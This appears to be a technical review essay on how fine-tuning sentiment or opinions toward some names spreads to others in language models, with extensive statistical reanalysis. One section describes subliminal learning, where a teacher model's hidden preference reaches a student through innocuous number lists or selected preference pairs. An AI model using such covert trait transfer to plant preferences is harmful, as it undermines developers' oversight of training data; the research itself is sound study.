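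The control examples are another difference, and they may have kept the model from becoming negative about everything. Liao and colleagues report no run without them, so their contribution is unknown. Negativity might also have spread further with more negative examples. Doubling these to 200 raised negativity about the trained brand only to 88%, 60% and 74%, but Liao and colleagues give no figures for the other brands with 200 examples.

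### Which names the partisan models got wrong

If the name view is right, fine-tuned models can work as opinion polls simply because they repeat what people wrote about each name. CommunityLM is a pair of models, one trained on Democratic tweets and the other on Republican tweets. When Jiang and colleagues prompted them with a name followed by "is the" or "are the", about 65% of the Republican model's output and 70% of the Democratic model's already appeared in the training tweets.

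With the best prompt, the models were right about all the names that the tweets mention least, although they should do worst on those names if they depend on what people tweeted about each one. Their accuracy of about 97% amounts to four errors in 150 predictions (five runs of 30 names). The name that Jiang and colleagues report as wrong is "White people", the fourth most often mentioned of the 30.

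| Name | Mentions in both sets of tweets | Gap between the parties' ratings (0–100 scale) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 5,487 | 5.9 | wrong |
| Hispanic people | 49 | 7.7 | right |
| Labor unions | 95 | 15.8 | right |
| Asian people | 102 | 5.5 | right |
| Anthony Fauci | 187 | 8.4 | right |

The models made no errors on the 16 public figures, including Fauci, Clarence Thomas (289 mentions) and Marco Rubio (298). Jiang and colleagues link the errors to how closely the parties agree, and "White people" has the second-smallest gap between the parties in the survey. The models seem to fail when the parties disagree little, rather than when there are few tweets to learn from.

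Some names are less rare than the counts suggest, though. "Hispanic people" appears 49 times, but "Hispanic" appears 2,866 times, and "Fauci" without the first name appears 2,150 times. A model can presumably connect those forms. Labor unions are a better test, because even the shorter search term "labor union" matches only 157 times in more than nine million tweets. The models got labor unions right with very little to copy, but that is only one name, and a random guess would have been right half the time.

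So these results don't support a strict version of the name view, in which the model needs many examples of each name. But they can't rule out a looser version, because every name on the list was in the training data.

### A harsher tone, and much harsher about "them"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) used the same collection of partisan tweets to study ingroup solidarity (speaking well of one's own group) and outgroup hostility (speaking badly of others). They fine-tuned 12 models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families, sampled sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", and used a classifier to label each one positive, neutral or negative.

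Before fine-tuning, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher after "We are" than after "They are". (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) The odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher after "They are". Fine-tuning on the tweets raised those figures to 361% and 550%.

These figures show that the gap between "we" and "they" widened, but a gap can widen while the overall tone goes up, down or nowhere. The 2023 preprint by Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, under the same title, includes a regression that separates the two changes. Multiplying its coefficients gives the effect of fine-tuning on each kind of sentence:

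| | "We are" | "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a positive sentence | × 1.02 | × 0.41 |
| Odds of a negative sentence | × 2.13 | × 7.24 |

Averaged over the 12 models, about 11% of the "We are" sentences and 19% of the "They are" sentences were negative before fine-tuning. Applying the ratios to those averages gives roughly 21% and 63% afterwards.

The models became more negative after both prompts, but far more so after "They are". On a logarithmic scale, the increase in negativity after "We are" was a little over a third as large as the increase after "They are". That fraction is a reasonable first estimate of how much of the increase came from a general shift in tone, but "We are" isn't a neutral prompt. Partisans often praise their own side, and learning to do the same could have reduced the increase after "We are", which would make the estimate too low. A prompt about a neutral subject,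 such as rivers, would have given a cleaner estimate.

The prompt "They are" names no entity, but one GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Republican tweets continued it with "the evil Democrats who have failed America". The tweets name the Democrats thousands of times, so some of the apparent hostility to outgroups in general may be hostility to particular names that the model supplied itself.

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on versions of the corpus with some or all of the positive sentences about "we" and negative sentences about "they" removed. Removing half of them made little difference. Removing all of both kinds brought solidarity and hostility down to about the original model's level or below it, so the group-specific effect depended on those sentences. But according to the preprint, even this last model had lost the original GPT-2's general leaning toward positive sentences,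 which means the remaining tweets were enough to change its tone.

GPT-4.1, a larger model, shows a similar mixture. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned it on slanted answers about economics, then tested it on 85 questions leading toward hard-right views and 85 leading toward hard-left views. A judge model scored the answers for extremity from 0 to 1.

| | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
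|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The right-leaning training made the model more extreme by 0.19 on hard-right questions and 0.20 on hard-left ones. Most or all of that increase looks like a general willingness to go along with extreme prompts on this test. Someone who asked only the hard-right questions would have attributed it all to the slant of the data. The left-leaning model changed three times as much on the hard-left questions as on the hard-right ones, so at least some of its change followed the slant. Graham and colleagues also found matching left and right shifts on ordinary political topics, so this doesn't undo their main result.

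### When preferences shift without examples

General changes to a model can affect some names more than others. In Parikh's brand study, preference optimisation raised some brands at the expense of others, although the answer pairs it used contain hardly any brand recommendations.

Parikh asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. Most models named Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but most chose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories. The named brands were mainly market leaders, while the picks tended to be smaller or more specialised, such as Firefox over Chrome, Signal over WhatsApp, and Sierra Nevada over Heineken.

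To find out when this preference forms, Parikh used three series of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The stages were pretraining; supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference optimisation; and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers. Parikh gave each copy a list of three brands, asked which it would pick, started its reply with "I'd pick", and measured the probability of each name. The table compares the panel's pick with the brand usually named, such as Brooks with Nike, and gives the pick's share of their combined probability.

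| | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Change during preference optimisation (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

Parikh then searched the 260,000 pairs of answers used for preference optimisation in OLMo 3, looking for requests for advice in the 26 categories. The answer marked better named the panel's pick first in only three cases, and the answer marked worse did so in one. Four examples can't plausibly explain a shift across 26 categories.

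Something similar happened outside brands. When Parikh asked OLMo 3 7B to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto was 5% after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference optimisation, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. A preference for pesto over ketchup isn't a sentiment about sauces as a category, and is hard to see as one about a trained name.

This could work through associations the model learned in pretraining. Tulu's base model continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, but continued "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10, so it seems to have associated Firefox with good advice before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may then have taught the model a general way of judging answers, which favoured whichever names the base model already associated with good judgment.

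A uniform shift in tone should move the Danube, Pearl City and Altoona by the same amount, but a new standard of judgment could raise one and lower another without any of them appearing in the fine-tuning data. This complicates a simple test of general tone. Parikh's results include a weak pattern of this kind. Preference optimisation tended to raise brands that were less obvious choices for the base model, with correlations between -0.14 and -0.23. In the 16 categories where the panel stuck with the usual brand, that brand's share did not fall, so the pattern wasn't simply avoidance of market leaders.

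Parikh suspects that the models that judged the answers influenced which brands Tulu recommends. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu's preference data, so its brand preferences could have affected which answers counted as better. When GPT-4o and Tulu's base model favoured different brands, preference optimisation moved Tulu 8 points toward GPT-4o's choice (90% interval 2 to 14). However, Parikh had to test the current GPT-4o rather than the 2024 version that rated the answers.

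The evidence from OLMo supports this explanation less well. In half of its pairs, the better answer comes from a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, and the worse one from a much smaller model. Treating Qwen as the teacher, Parikh found changes of -4 and +3 points toward the brands Qwen favours in the two OLMo series, neither distinguishable from zero. This doesn't refute the explanation, because a dozen models judged the other half of the pairs, but only the Tulu evidence supports it directly.

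There are other reasons for caution. The biggest shift, 24 points in OLMo 3 7B, was in probabilities. When Parikh sampled actual picks from that model's own lists of recommendations, the preferred brand's share rose only from 34% to 36% during preference optimisation, then to 42% after reinforcement learning. In the other two series, its share of sampled picks rose by 11 and 15 points during preference optimisation. All three series come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe. The questions were short and gave no information about the person asking. The data search covered only explicit requests for recommendations, so it could have missed praise for Brooks in an answer about marathon training.

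### Numbers that carry a love of cats

Even a perfect search for names would not prove that the data contains nothing relevant. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an effect called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. The student may then say "cat" much more often when asked for its favourite animal.

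Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, explain how lists of numbers can contain this information. Let $s^*$ be the teacher's instruction and $p(\cdot \mid x, s)$ the probabilities that the original model gives to possible continuations of a list $x$ under some instruction $s$. If the data comes from the teacher, the average error in predicting it under instruction $s$ is

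$$L(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

The last term measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. It is never negative and is zero when they are identical, so no instruction can predict the data better than the teacher's own. Under mild conditions, no other instruction does equally well. An instruction to love cats can be detected even if the word "cat" never appears, as long as it makes some numbers slightly more likely and others slightly less, and there are enough lists to show the difference.

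The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, but the idea also works in practice. Hu, Koyejo and Potts took numbers generated by teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and searched for the instruction that best predicted them. They recovered an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. They could sometimes recover the preference even when a student trained on the same data had not acquired it, so a particular fine-tuning run can fail to pass on a preference that the data contains.

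Nief and colleagues found that the transfer of a preference from a teacher model to a student is fragile. They used LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. A setting called the rank controls how complex the addition can be. In one series of tests, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers about its favourite animal. At rank 32, the student did so in 50.4% of answers when it had the same opening instructions as in training ("You are Qwen..."), but in only 12.9% without them. The effect weakened at very low and very high ranks, and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

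Other versions of the effect come closer to brands than animals and numbers do. Hu, Koyejo and Potts cite work in which unrelated data transferred sentiment toward political figures. They also describe a method that selects pairs from an existing preference dataset, without generating new text, according to how well the pairs agree with an instruction. Training on the selected pairs can give a model the corresponding trait, even if a different model selected them. A judge model that marks answers as better or worse does something similar, so this is one way Parikh's brand preferences could have arisen, though no experiment has shown that they did.

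Hidden signals are a less likely explanation for the city and company results. People wrote the restaurant reviews, so there was no teacher model whose sentiment toward Nike or Pearl City could have left traces in the text. When a model writes the training data, it is sensible to use one unrelated to the model being trained, because subliminal learning is most reliable between models with the same origin. For this reason, Graham and colleagues used Claude Opus 4 to write their economics answers.

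### What control examples can and can't prevent

Researchers who want fine-tuning to affect one subject often add text about others. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied a model's internal activity with and without this extra text. They ran ordinary web pages through a model before and after fine-tuning and compared its activity over the first five tokens of each page. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the pages were unrelated to it. When they strengthened that difference in a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about methods for making cakes.

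The change looks general in the sense that it is present whatever the model is reading. It was also partly harmful. When Minder and colleagues removed it from three models, all three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning text, but two got better at predicting unrelated web text. They interpret this as overfitting, because every training example concerned the same subject and the models could therefore reduce their errors by keeping that subject constantly active.

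Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the traces. Adding 4,000 web pages to 40,000 fine-tuning documents made a clear difference, and with 80,000 pages the text from the strengthened models was close to normal. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first 4,000 pages brought the traces down to the normal level, but they also made the model less likely to treat as true the false facts it was meant to learn. This second effect was smaller in the other two models.

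Minder and colleagues measured traces of a subject, not sentiment toward other names, so their result doesn't show that mixing keeps criticism of Boeing away from Airbus. The calculation with shared and individual parts gives some idea of when it would. Add a third part, $g$, which all prompts share, whatever they are about. If the parts are unrelated, the first step of training on $N$ sentences about one company changes sentiment by

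$$\Delta_{\text{other subjects}} = \eta N |g|^2$$

$$\Delta_{\text{other companies}} = \eta N \left(|g|^2 + |c|^2\right)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{trained company}} = \eta N \left(|g|^2 + |c|^2 + |u|^2\right)$$

Balanced examples on many unrelated subjects push the first change back toward zero. That removes most of the $|g|^2$ term from all three lines but leaves $|c|^2$, the part that companies share, unchanged. To keep that part small too, the control examples would have to include other companies.

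The brand experiment is stronger evidence for the name view because the control examples of Liao and colleagues were on unrelated subjects. The models could have fit the training data by criticizing companies in general, but they criticized only one. The controls may well explain why general tone hardly changed, but they don't readily explain why criticism of Boeing didn't extend to Volkswagen.

The same reasoning fits a result that might seem to contradict Minder and colleagues. Graham and colleagues report that the political shifts in their models persisted when they mixed generic data into the slanted economics answers. Generic data can keep a model's overall tone steady, but if it contains little about politics, it does little to stop a political lean learned from questions about tax from spreading to answers about prisons.

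## Does class imbalance explain why unseen cities did not follow?

Susaiyah and colleagues suggest that unseen cities did not follow the training partly because of class imbalance, but they don't say what was unequal or by how much. They could mean that the reviews contain more praise than criticism, that more training sentences name companies than cities, or that one category has far more distinct names than the other.

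Any explanation has to account for two results. At the strictest pairing of companies with praise and cities with criticism ($p = 1$), sentiment rose after unseen companies but hardly changed after unseen cities. And as $p$ increased, sentiment toward unseen cities rose slightly instead of falling. An excess of praise over criticism, or of sentences about companies, can explain the result at $p = 1$ but not the trend. An unequal number of names could in principle affect the trend, but it probably isn't the explanation either.

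### Counting the sentences

The calculation below isn't in their paper, but it uses only their rule for building the corpus. Suppose the reviews contain $R$ favourable sentences for every unfavourable one, and each sentence names one city or company. A share $p$ of the favourable sentences name companies, as do $1-p$ of the unfavourable ones, and all the others name cities. The favourable share of each category's sentences is then

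$$F_{\text{cities}}(p) = \frac{(1-p)R}{(1-p)R + p} \qquad\qquad F_{\text{companies}}(p) = \frac{pR}{pR + 1 - p}$$

With 100,000 sentences and $R = 4$, there are 80,000 favourable sentences and 20,000 unfavourable ones to divide up:

| $p$ | Cities: favourable / unfavourable | Favourable share | Companies: favourable / unfavourable | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 / 0 | 100% | 0 / 20,000 | 0% |
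| 0.2 | 64,000 / 4,000 | 94% | 16,000 / 16,000 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40,000 / 10,000 | 80% | 40,000 / 10,000 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 16,000 / 16,000 | 50% | 64,000 / 4,000 | 94% |
| 1 | 0 / 20,000 | 0% | 80,000 / 0 | 100% |

Cities get exactly as much praise as criticism at $p = 0.8$, even though that value sounds like a strong pairing of cities with criticism. Text about cities is mostly unfavourable only when $p$ is above $R/(1+R)$, which is 0.8 here because $R = 4$. The threshold would be 0.67 if $R$ were 2, and 0.89 if $R$ were 8.

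The real value of $R$ is uncertain because Oraby and colleagues don't say how much rarer the negative sentences are. Anyone can easily count them by downloading the corpus, which includes sentiment labels, from UC Santa Cruz's *YelpNLG* page. But $R$ would still depend on how Susaiyah and colleagues treated sentences from three-star reviews, which are labelled neutral. They mention only positive and negative reviews, so they may have dropped the neutral sentences or counted them as one or the other. The figures for $R = 4$ are therefore only an illustration.

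### Why unseen cities hardly changed at the strictest pairing

At $p = 1$ and $R = 4$, companies get four times as many sentences as cities. In the calculation with shared and individual parts, the first training step changes sentiment toward a category's unseen members in proportion to the number of favourable sentences about that category minus the number of unfavourable ones. That difference is +80,000 for companies and -20,000 for cities, so sentiment toward unseen cities should fall only a quarter as much as sentiment toward unseen companies rises.

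A quarter of the companies' average rise of 0.187 is 0.047. A fall of that size is within the 95% interval for the six unseen cities, which runs from -0.07 to +0.04.

A general rise in sentiment could have hidden even that small fall. The corpus has 60,000 more favourable sentences than unfavourable ones, which should raise sentiment a little after any prompt. If the part of the model's representation that all prompts share has a third of the weight of the part that cities share, the general rise exactly cancels the cities' fall ($60{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 20{,}000$). The excess of favourable sentences could therefore explain the result at $p = 1$ even if the model did generalise.

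### Swapping the two lists of names

The trend across different values of $p$ is much harder to explain this way. For a corpus of $N$ sentences, the favourable sentences minus the unfavourable ones come to

$$D_{\text{companies}}(p) = N\left(p - \frac{1}{1+R}\right) \qquad\qquad D_{\text{cities}}(p) = N\left(\frac{R}{1+R} - p\right)$$

As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the companies' difference rises by $N$ and the cities' difference falls by $N$, whatever the value of $R$. In the example, companies go from -20,000 to +80,000 and cities from +80,000 to -20,000. The excess of praise changes each line's endpoints but not its slope. On this calculation, sentiment toward unseen cities should fall over the whole range by as much as sentiment toward unseen companies rises.

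Those straight lines come from a simplified model of the first training step, but a more general argument is available. Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ in the formula for companies gives the formula for cities. For example, companies appear in 16,000 favourable and 16,000 unfavourable sentences at $p = 0.2$, and cities do at $p = 0.8$. Changing $p$ to $1-p$ therefore has the same effect as swapping the company and city names and leaving the sentences otherwise unchanged.

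A swap leaves everything about the sentences unchanged, including how many there are, how harsh they are and how often their sentiment labels are wrong. So if the names made no difference, a graph of sentiment toward unseen cities would be the mirror image of the one for unseen companies. This would be true no matter how unequal the praise and criticism were or how complicated the model's learning was.

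In GPT-2, the correlations between $p$ and sentiment were nearly equal and opposite for seen companies (+0.92) and seen cities (-0.91). The correlation for unseen companies was +0.89. Assuming the tested values of $p$ are spaced evenly around 0.5, the correlation for unseen cities should have been near -0.89, but it was +0.64.

Unequal praise does bend the graphs. When $R = 4$, the favourable share for cities falls only from 100% to 80% in the first half of the range, then from 80% to 0% in the second half. But this has little effect on the correlation between $p$ and the cities' favourable share, which is still -0.93 across eleven evenly spaced values of $p$.

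This argument assumes that Susaiyah and colleagues built the corpus as they describe. If, for instance, they took the favourable sentences about cities from a smaller pool than those about companies, the results needn't mirror each other. They report no repeated runs, so chance may also have contributed, but the sign is wrong in all three models. If neither explains the result, the cause has to be something about the names, such as how many there were, how much the base model knew about them, or which ones it treated as similar.

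### A mirror image in six languages

The expected mirror image does appear in an experiment that paired sentiment with languages. In *Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning*, Jung and van der Plas (2024) trained multilingual BERT, an early language model, to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews. Their skewed training set had equal numbers of each rating and equal numbers of reviews in each language, but the French, Spanish and Japanese reviews were mostly favourable and the German, English and Chinese ones were mostly unfavourable.

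They then tested the model on reviews in which each rating made up 20% of every language:

| | One star | Five stars |
|---|---|---|
| French, Spanish, Japanese: training data | 6.6% | 33.3% |
| French, Spanish, Japanese: predictions | 13.9% | 25.8% |
| German, English, Chinese: training data | 33.3% | 6.6% |
| German, English, Chinese: predictions | 27.3% | 14.7% |

The predictions followed the language in both directions, and each figure was 5 to 8 points from the true 20%. The model learned about as much from the unfavourable pairing as from the favourable one. The language affected the predictions even though the text of each review was better evidence of its rating.

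The skew also made the languages easier to tell apart inside the model. Jung and van der Plas trained a simple classifier to identify a review's language from the model's internal activity. It was right 61% of the time after balanced training and 85% after skewed training. They also estimated how much each word contributed to a predicted rating. After skewed training, words with no bearing on the rating influenced the prediction merely because of their language.

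To repair this, they gave each training example a weight based on its language and its label:

$$w_{c,l} = \frac{n_l}{C \cdot n_{c,l}}$$

where $n_l$ is the number of examples in language $l$, $n_{c,l}$ is the number of those with label $c$, and $C$ is the number of labels. Rare combinations, such as a five-star review in German, then count for more. Accuracy had fallen from 58.0% to 55.6% because of the skew, and the weights brought it back to 56.9%. In a task with only French and English, where the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, accuracy went from 81.0% to 78.3% and then back to 79.5%. With another multilingual model, XLM-R, the weights recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy in both tasks.

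Applying the same weights to the city and company corpus would remove the pairing of category and sentiment that the model is meant to learn. At $p = 0.8$ and $R = 4$, each unfavourable sentence about a company would count 8.5 times and each favourable one 0.53 times, leaving companies with as much criticism as praise. A better test of the effect of unequal praise would be to count every unfavourable sentence four times, whether it is about a city or a company. At $p = 1$, cities and companies would then have equal weight but opposite sentiment. However, balancing may not be enough to make a small model write negatively, as Feldman and colleagues found when they balanced their star ratings.

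A review's language is also far easier to detect than whether a name belongs to a city. Nearly every word of a review indicates its language, and the model had seen all six languages in training. So this experiment is evidence that models learn a skewed pairing in both directions, but it doesn't test whether they extend such a pairing to names absent from fine-tuning.

### What happens outside the training questions

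The closest modern experiment on unseen items is by Liu and colleagues, who varied the mixture of opinions in the training data much as Susaiyah and colleagues varied $p$. The comparison is indirect because Liu and colleagues studied answers to survey questions, not sentiment toward names.

Their questions come from surveys of American adults by the Pew Research Center. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept the questions where the two groups' most common answers were on opposite sides of the scale. That left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

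They used half of each set for training, rewriting each question in 25 ways, and held out the other half. The eleven mixtures for a pair contained the same questions and differed only in each group's share of the answers. They trained the base models of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, each with seven or eight billion parameters.

Each model went through five training paths. All began with ordinary fine-tuning, and one stopped there. The others added preference optimisation (DPO), reinforcement learning that rewarded answers matching one of the groups, or both in either order. The earlier stages used an even mixture, so any lean came mainly from the final stage.

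To score a model, Liu and colleagues took the answers that matched either group's most common answer and calculated the share that matched the first group's. An even split is 50%. Averaged over the eight mixtures from 10% to 90% that are neither even nor completely one-sided, the training data leans 25 points away from an even split. Adding the changes they report gives the models' average lean in the same direction:

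| Training path | Questions in the training data | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 40 points | 20 points |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 42 points | 18 points |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 34 points | 17 points |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | 29 points | 15 points |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO | 38 points | 16 points |

The models exaggerated the lean on trained questions in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, subject and training path, and leaned about half as far on the other questions. The subject affected the lean on the other questions more than the path did. For party, the lean was about 22 points on the other questions and 37 on the trained ones. For religion it was about 20 and 38, and for education 10 and 35. Perhaps a person's answer to one political question predicts their answers to others better than an answer typical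 of graduates does.

Part of the exaggeration comes from the scoring method, which counts only the most probable answer. A model that gives the majority answer a probability of 60% gets the same score as one that gives it 90%. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the scores from all the probabilities, the exaggeration shrank on every path but didn't disappear. Susaiyah and colleagues averaged the sentiment of many sampled continuations, which is closer to this second method.

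If sentiment toward unseen names levels off once either group supplies more than about 70% of the answers, as the lean on the other questions did, most of the change would happen while the favourable share is between 30% and 70%. With $R = 4$, the share is in that range only when $p$ is between about 0.63 and 0.90 for cities, and between about 0.10 and 0.37 for companies. An experiment with only a few values of $p$ could easily miss most of the change.

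But it would be just as easy to miss for companies as for cities. Levelling off also flattens a trend without reversing it. So even if sentiment works like survey answers, this doesn't explain why unseen companies followed $p$ closely and unseen cities didn't follow it at all.

There is also reason to doubt that the models learned opinions. Liu and colleagues retested them on the trained questions with the answer options in reverse order, so that the answer previously numbered 1 came last. In most cases, the effect of the training mixture reversed too. The models seem to have learned, at least in part, to choose particular option numbers rather than what the options meant. Liu and colleagues note that chat models without this training are also sensitive to the order of options.

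A preference for certain numbers could explain much of the lean on questions outside the training data. On 67% of the trained religion questions, the evangelicals' most common answer had a higher number than the other group's. If the same is true of the remaining religion questions, a model that had learned only to prefer high numbers would side with the evangelicals on 67% of them. That is a lean of 17 points, and the models showed 20. The lean would also level off, because more one-sided training could not push it above 17 points. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it may not apply equally to party and education, but it makes their experiment weaker evidence about how opinions spread.

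Sentiment scores from free text don't have this problem because there are no option numbers to learn. They could have a similar problem if a model learns another feature that correlates with the category, such as name length.

### Reasoning, rebalancing and imitation

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning in the training examples to support answers the researchers had chosen. On questions in the training data, these models' answers stayed close to the training mixture instead of exaggerating it. On other questions, their answers still shifted with the mixture, but less than those of the models that answered directly.

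Adding unrelated material helped less. Liu and colleagues mixed the opinion data with up to five times as many general-knowledge questions. On the trained questions, the models still exaggerated the lean. Adding more general-knowledge questions than opinion questions did not consistently improve the results further.

Whether balanced data can undo an existing lean depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues began with eleven copies of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning, on a mixture between 40% and 60%, brought every copy to an even split. Preference optimisation on an even mixture left the copies close to where they had started. With preference optimisation followed by reinforcement learning, 4 of the 11 Llama copies, 5 Qwen copies and 8 OLMo copies never reached an even split, whatever the final mixture.

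Susaiyah and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, the method that followed the latest data most closely. Their explanation is fairly easy to test, because if an excess of praise caused their result for cities, training on balanced data should change that result.

A model's lean can also spread to another model through data that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues took pairs of Llama models with opposite leans and had each answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests of common sense, general knowledge and arithmetic. They then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers, and compared the survey answers of the students of opposed teachers:

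| | Gap on trained survey questions | Gap on other survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 62.8 points | 29.2 points |
| Students (Llama 3.2, 3B) | 3.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Students (Qwen3, 1.7B) | 1.5 points | 1.0 points |
| Students (OLMo 2, 1B) | 5.6 points | 3.8 points |

The students picked up only a small part of their teachers' lean, but the average gap was positive for every student model, subject, test and training path. OLMo, which is from a different model family than the Llama teachers, had the largest gap. So the effect doesn't seem to require the teacher and student to share an origin, although subliminal learning is most reliable when they do.

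Option numbers may also have contributed. On the common-sense test, which has two numbered options, opposed teachers that had followed the same training path differed by as much as 65 points in how often they chose "1". A student could learn that habit and apply it to the survey questions. The habit can't easily explain the whole effect, because the students also differed when the tests had lettered options or answers written out in full.

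### How many cities were there?

The number of distinct names is the one kind of imbalance that could stop unseen cities from mirroring unseen companies. In the calculation with shared and individual parts, the more names the training text contains, the more of the effect reaches unseen ones. If the individual part again has ten times the weight of the shared part, the shares are:

| Names in the training text | Share of the effect that reaches unseen names |
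|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,600 | 99% |

If the training text contained 1,600 companies but only a handful of cities, sentiment would extend readily to unseen companies and much less to unseen cities, while seen cities would still follow the training. The results are close to this pattern, except that unseen cities showed a slight upward trend, where the imbalance would produce a weak downward one.

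Susaiyah and colleagues don't report how many cities they used, but a short list is unlikely. They took the names from a database of American postal codes, which could easily supply thousands. Their sample output also suggests a long list. Thirty continuations of the three unfavourable openings from the fine-tuned OPT model contain about 40 different cities, and only Huntsville and Clifton appear twice.

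Those two repeats allow a rough estimate of $K$, the number of cities the model picked from. Some 43 mentions make 903 possible pairs. If the model picked each city equally often, about $903/K$ of them would match, so two matches suggest that $K$ is around 450. If it favoured some cities, $K$ would probably be higher. The estimate is very uncertain, because the researchers may have chosen the samples for variety and the model could have produced cities that were not in its training text. But a list of only ten cities would be hard to reconcile with 40 different names.

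The list of cities being much longer than the list of companies doesn't explain the difference between seen and unseen cities either. In this calculation, adding names makes seen and unseen cities behave more alike, but in the experiment they behaved very differently. With 450 cities in the training text, the individual part would need more than 4,000 times the weight of the shared part for unseen cities to show less than a tenth of the effect found in seen ones. At that ratio, the base model would hardly represent the names as members of one category.

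## Does pretraining coverage explain it?

Susaiyah and colleagues' second explanation for the results on unseen cities is weak coverage in GPT-2's pretraining text. If the model hardly represents Altoona and Pearl City as the same kind of thing, it is unlikely to extend criticism of one to the other. The hypothesis is that a model can extend a category's sentiment to a new name only if it recognises the name as a member of that category. Fine-tuning a model to write negatively about cities would therefore not change what it writes about Parkville unless pretraining, or the name itself, marks Parkville as a city.

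Swapping the two lists of names leaves the sentences unchanged, so unequal praise can't explain why the results differ between cities and companies. Pretraining coverage could, because what the base model learned about a name in pretraining stays with that name after the swap.

### Why a small model might not recognise a town

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used a linear formula (a linear probe) to predict each place's latitude and longitude from a language model's internal activity as it processed the place's name. For places in the United States, the probe explained 80% of the variation in location with Llama 2 7B and 86% with Llama 2 70B. Accuracy fell as models got smaller, down to Pythia 160M, which is about the size of the models in the city and company study. For places within New York City, many as obscure as the Borden Avenue Bridge, the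 probe explained only 22% with Llama 2 7B. They also left out American places with few residents or page views, so a postal database of towns is probably harder than their list.

Many small towns share their names with other things. The fine-tuned OPT model's sample output includes Hope, which is usually an ordinary word, Clifton, which is often a surname, and Winchester, which is also a rifle. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) lists this kind of ambiguity as a main obstacle to identifying which entity a name refers to. The surrounding text normally resolves it, but Susaiyah and colleagues prompted their model with the name alone.

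Models do not always recognize names that appear often in their pretraining text. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, asked models to pick out the entity mentioned in a passage. The models generally did best on names that occur roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in a large web corpus. They did worse on names with fewer than ten occurrences and on names with more than a million, many of which have other meanings in Arabic. The drop for very common names was much smaller in English, although English names can also have other meanings, as with a town called Hope.

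The model also receives rare names in fragments, because a tokeniser cuts text into pieces from a fixed list and only fairly common words get a piece of their own. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied 3,757 American first names in GPT-2 and three other models. In GPT-2, the rank correlation between a name's frequency and whether it had its own piece was 0.77. GPT-2's internal representation of a rare name also changed less from one sentence to another. Wolfe and Caliskan attributed this to overfitting. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, later withdrew a second measurement that had supported that interpretation. If town names behave like first names, GPT-2 may receive "Moulton" as two or three fragments that it has mostly seen in other words.

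Susaiyah and colleagues may have made names harder to recognize by writing some with the second word in lower case, such as "Fort madison" and "West covina". Gurnee and Tegmark tested a different change, writing whole names in capitals, and found that it made their probe somewhat less accurate.

Company names more often indicate what kind of thing they refer to. Twenty of OPT's sample continuations of favourable openings mention 33 different companies, 17 of which have a word such as Bank, Energy, Steel or Telecom in their names. Hunan Valin Steel may be as rare as Parkville in GPT-2's pretraining text, but the word Steel marks it as a business.

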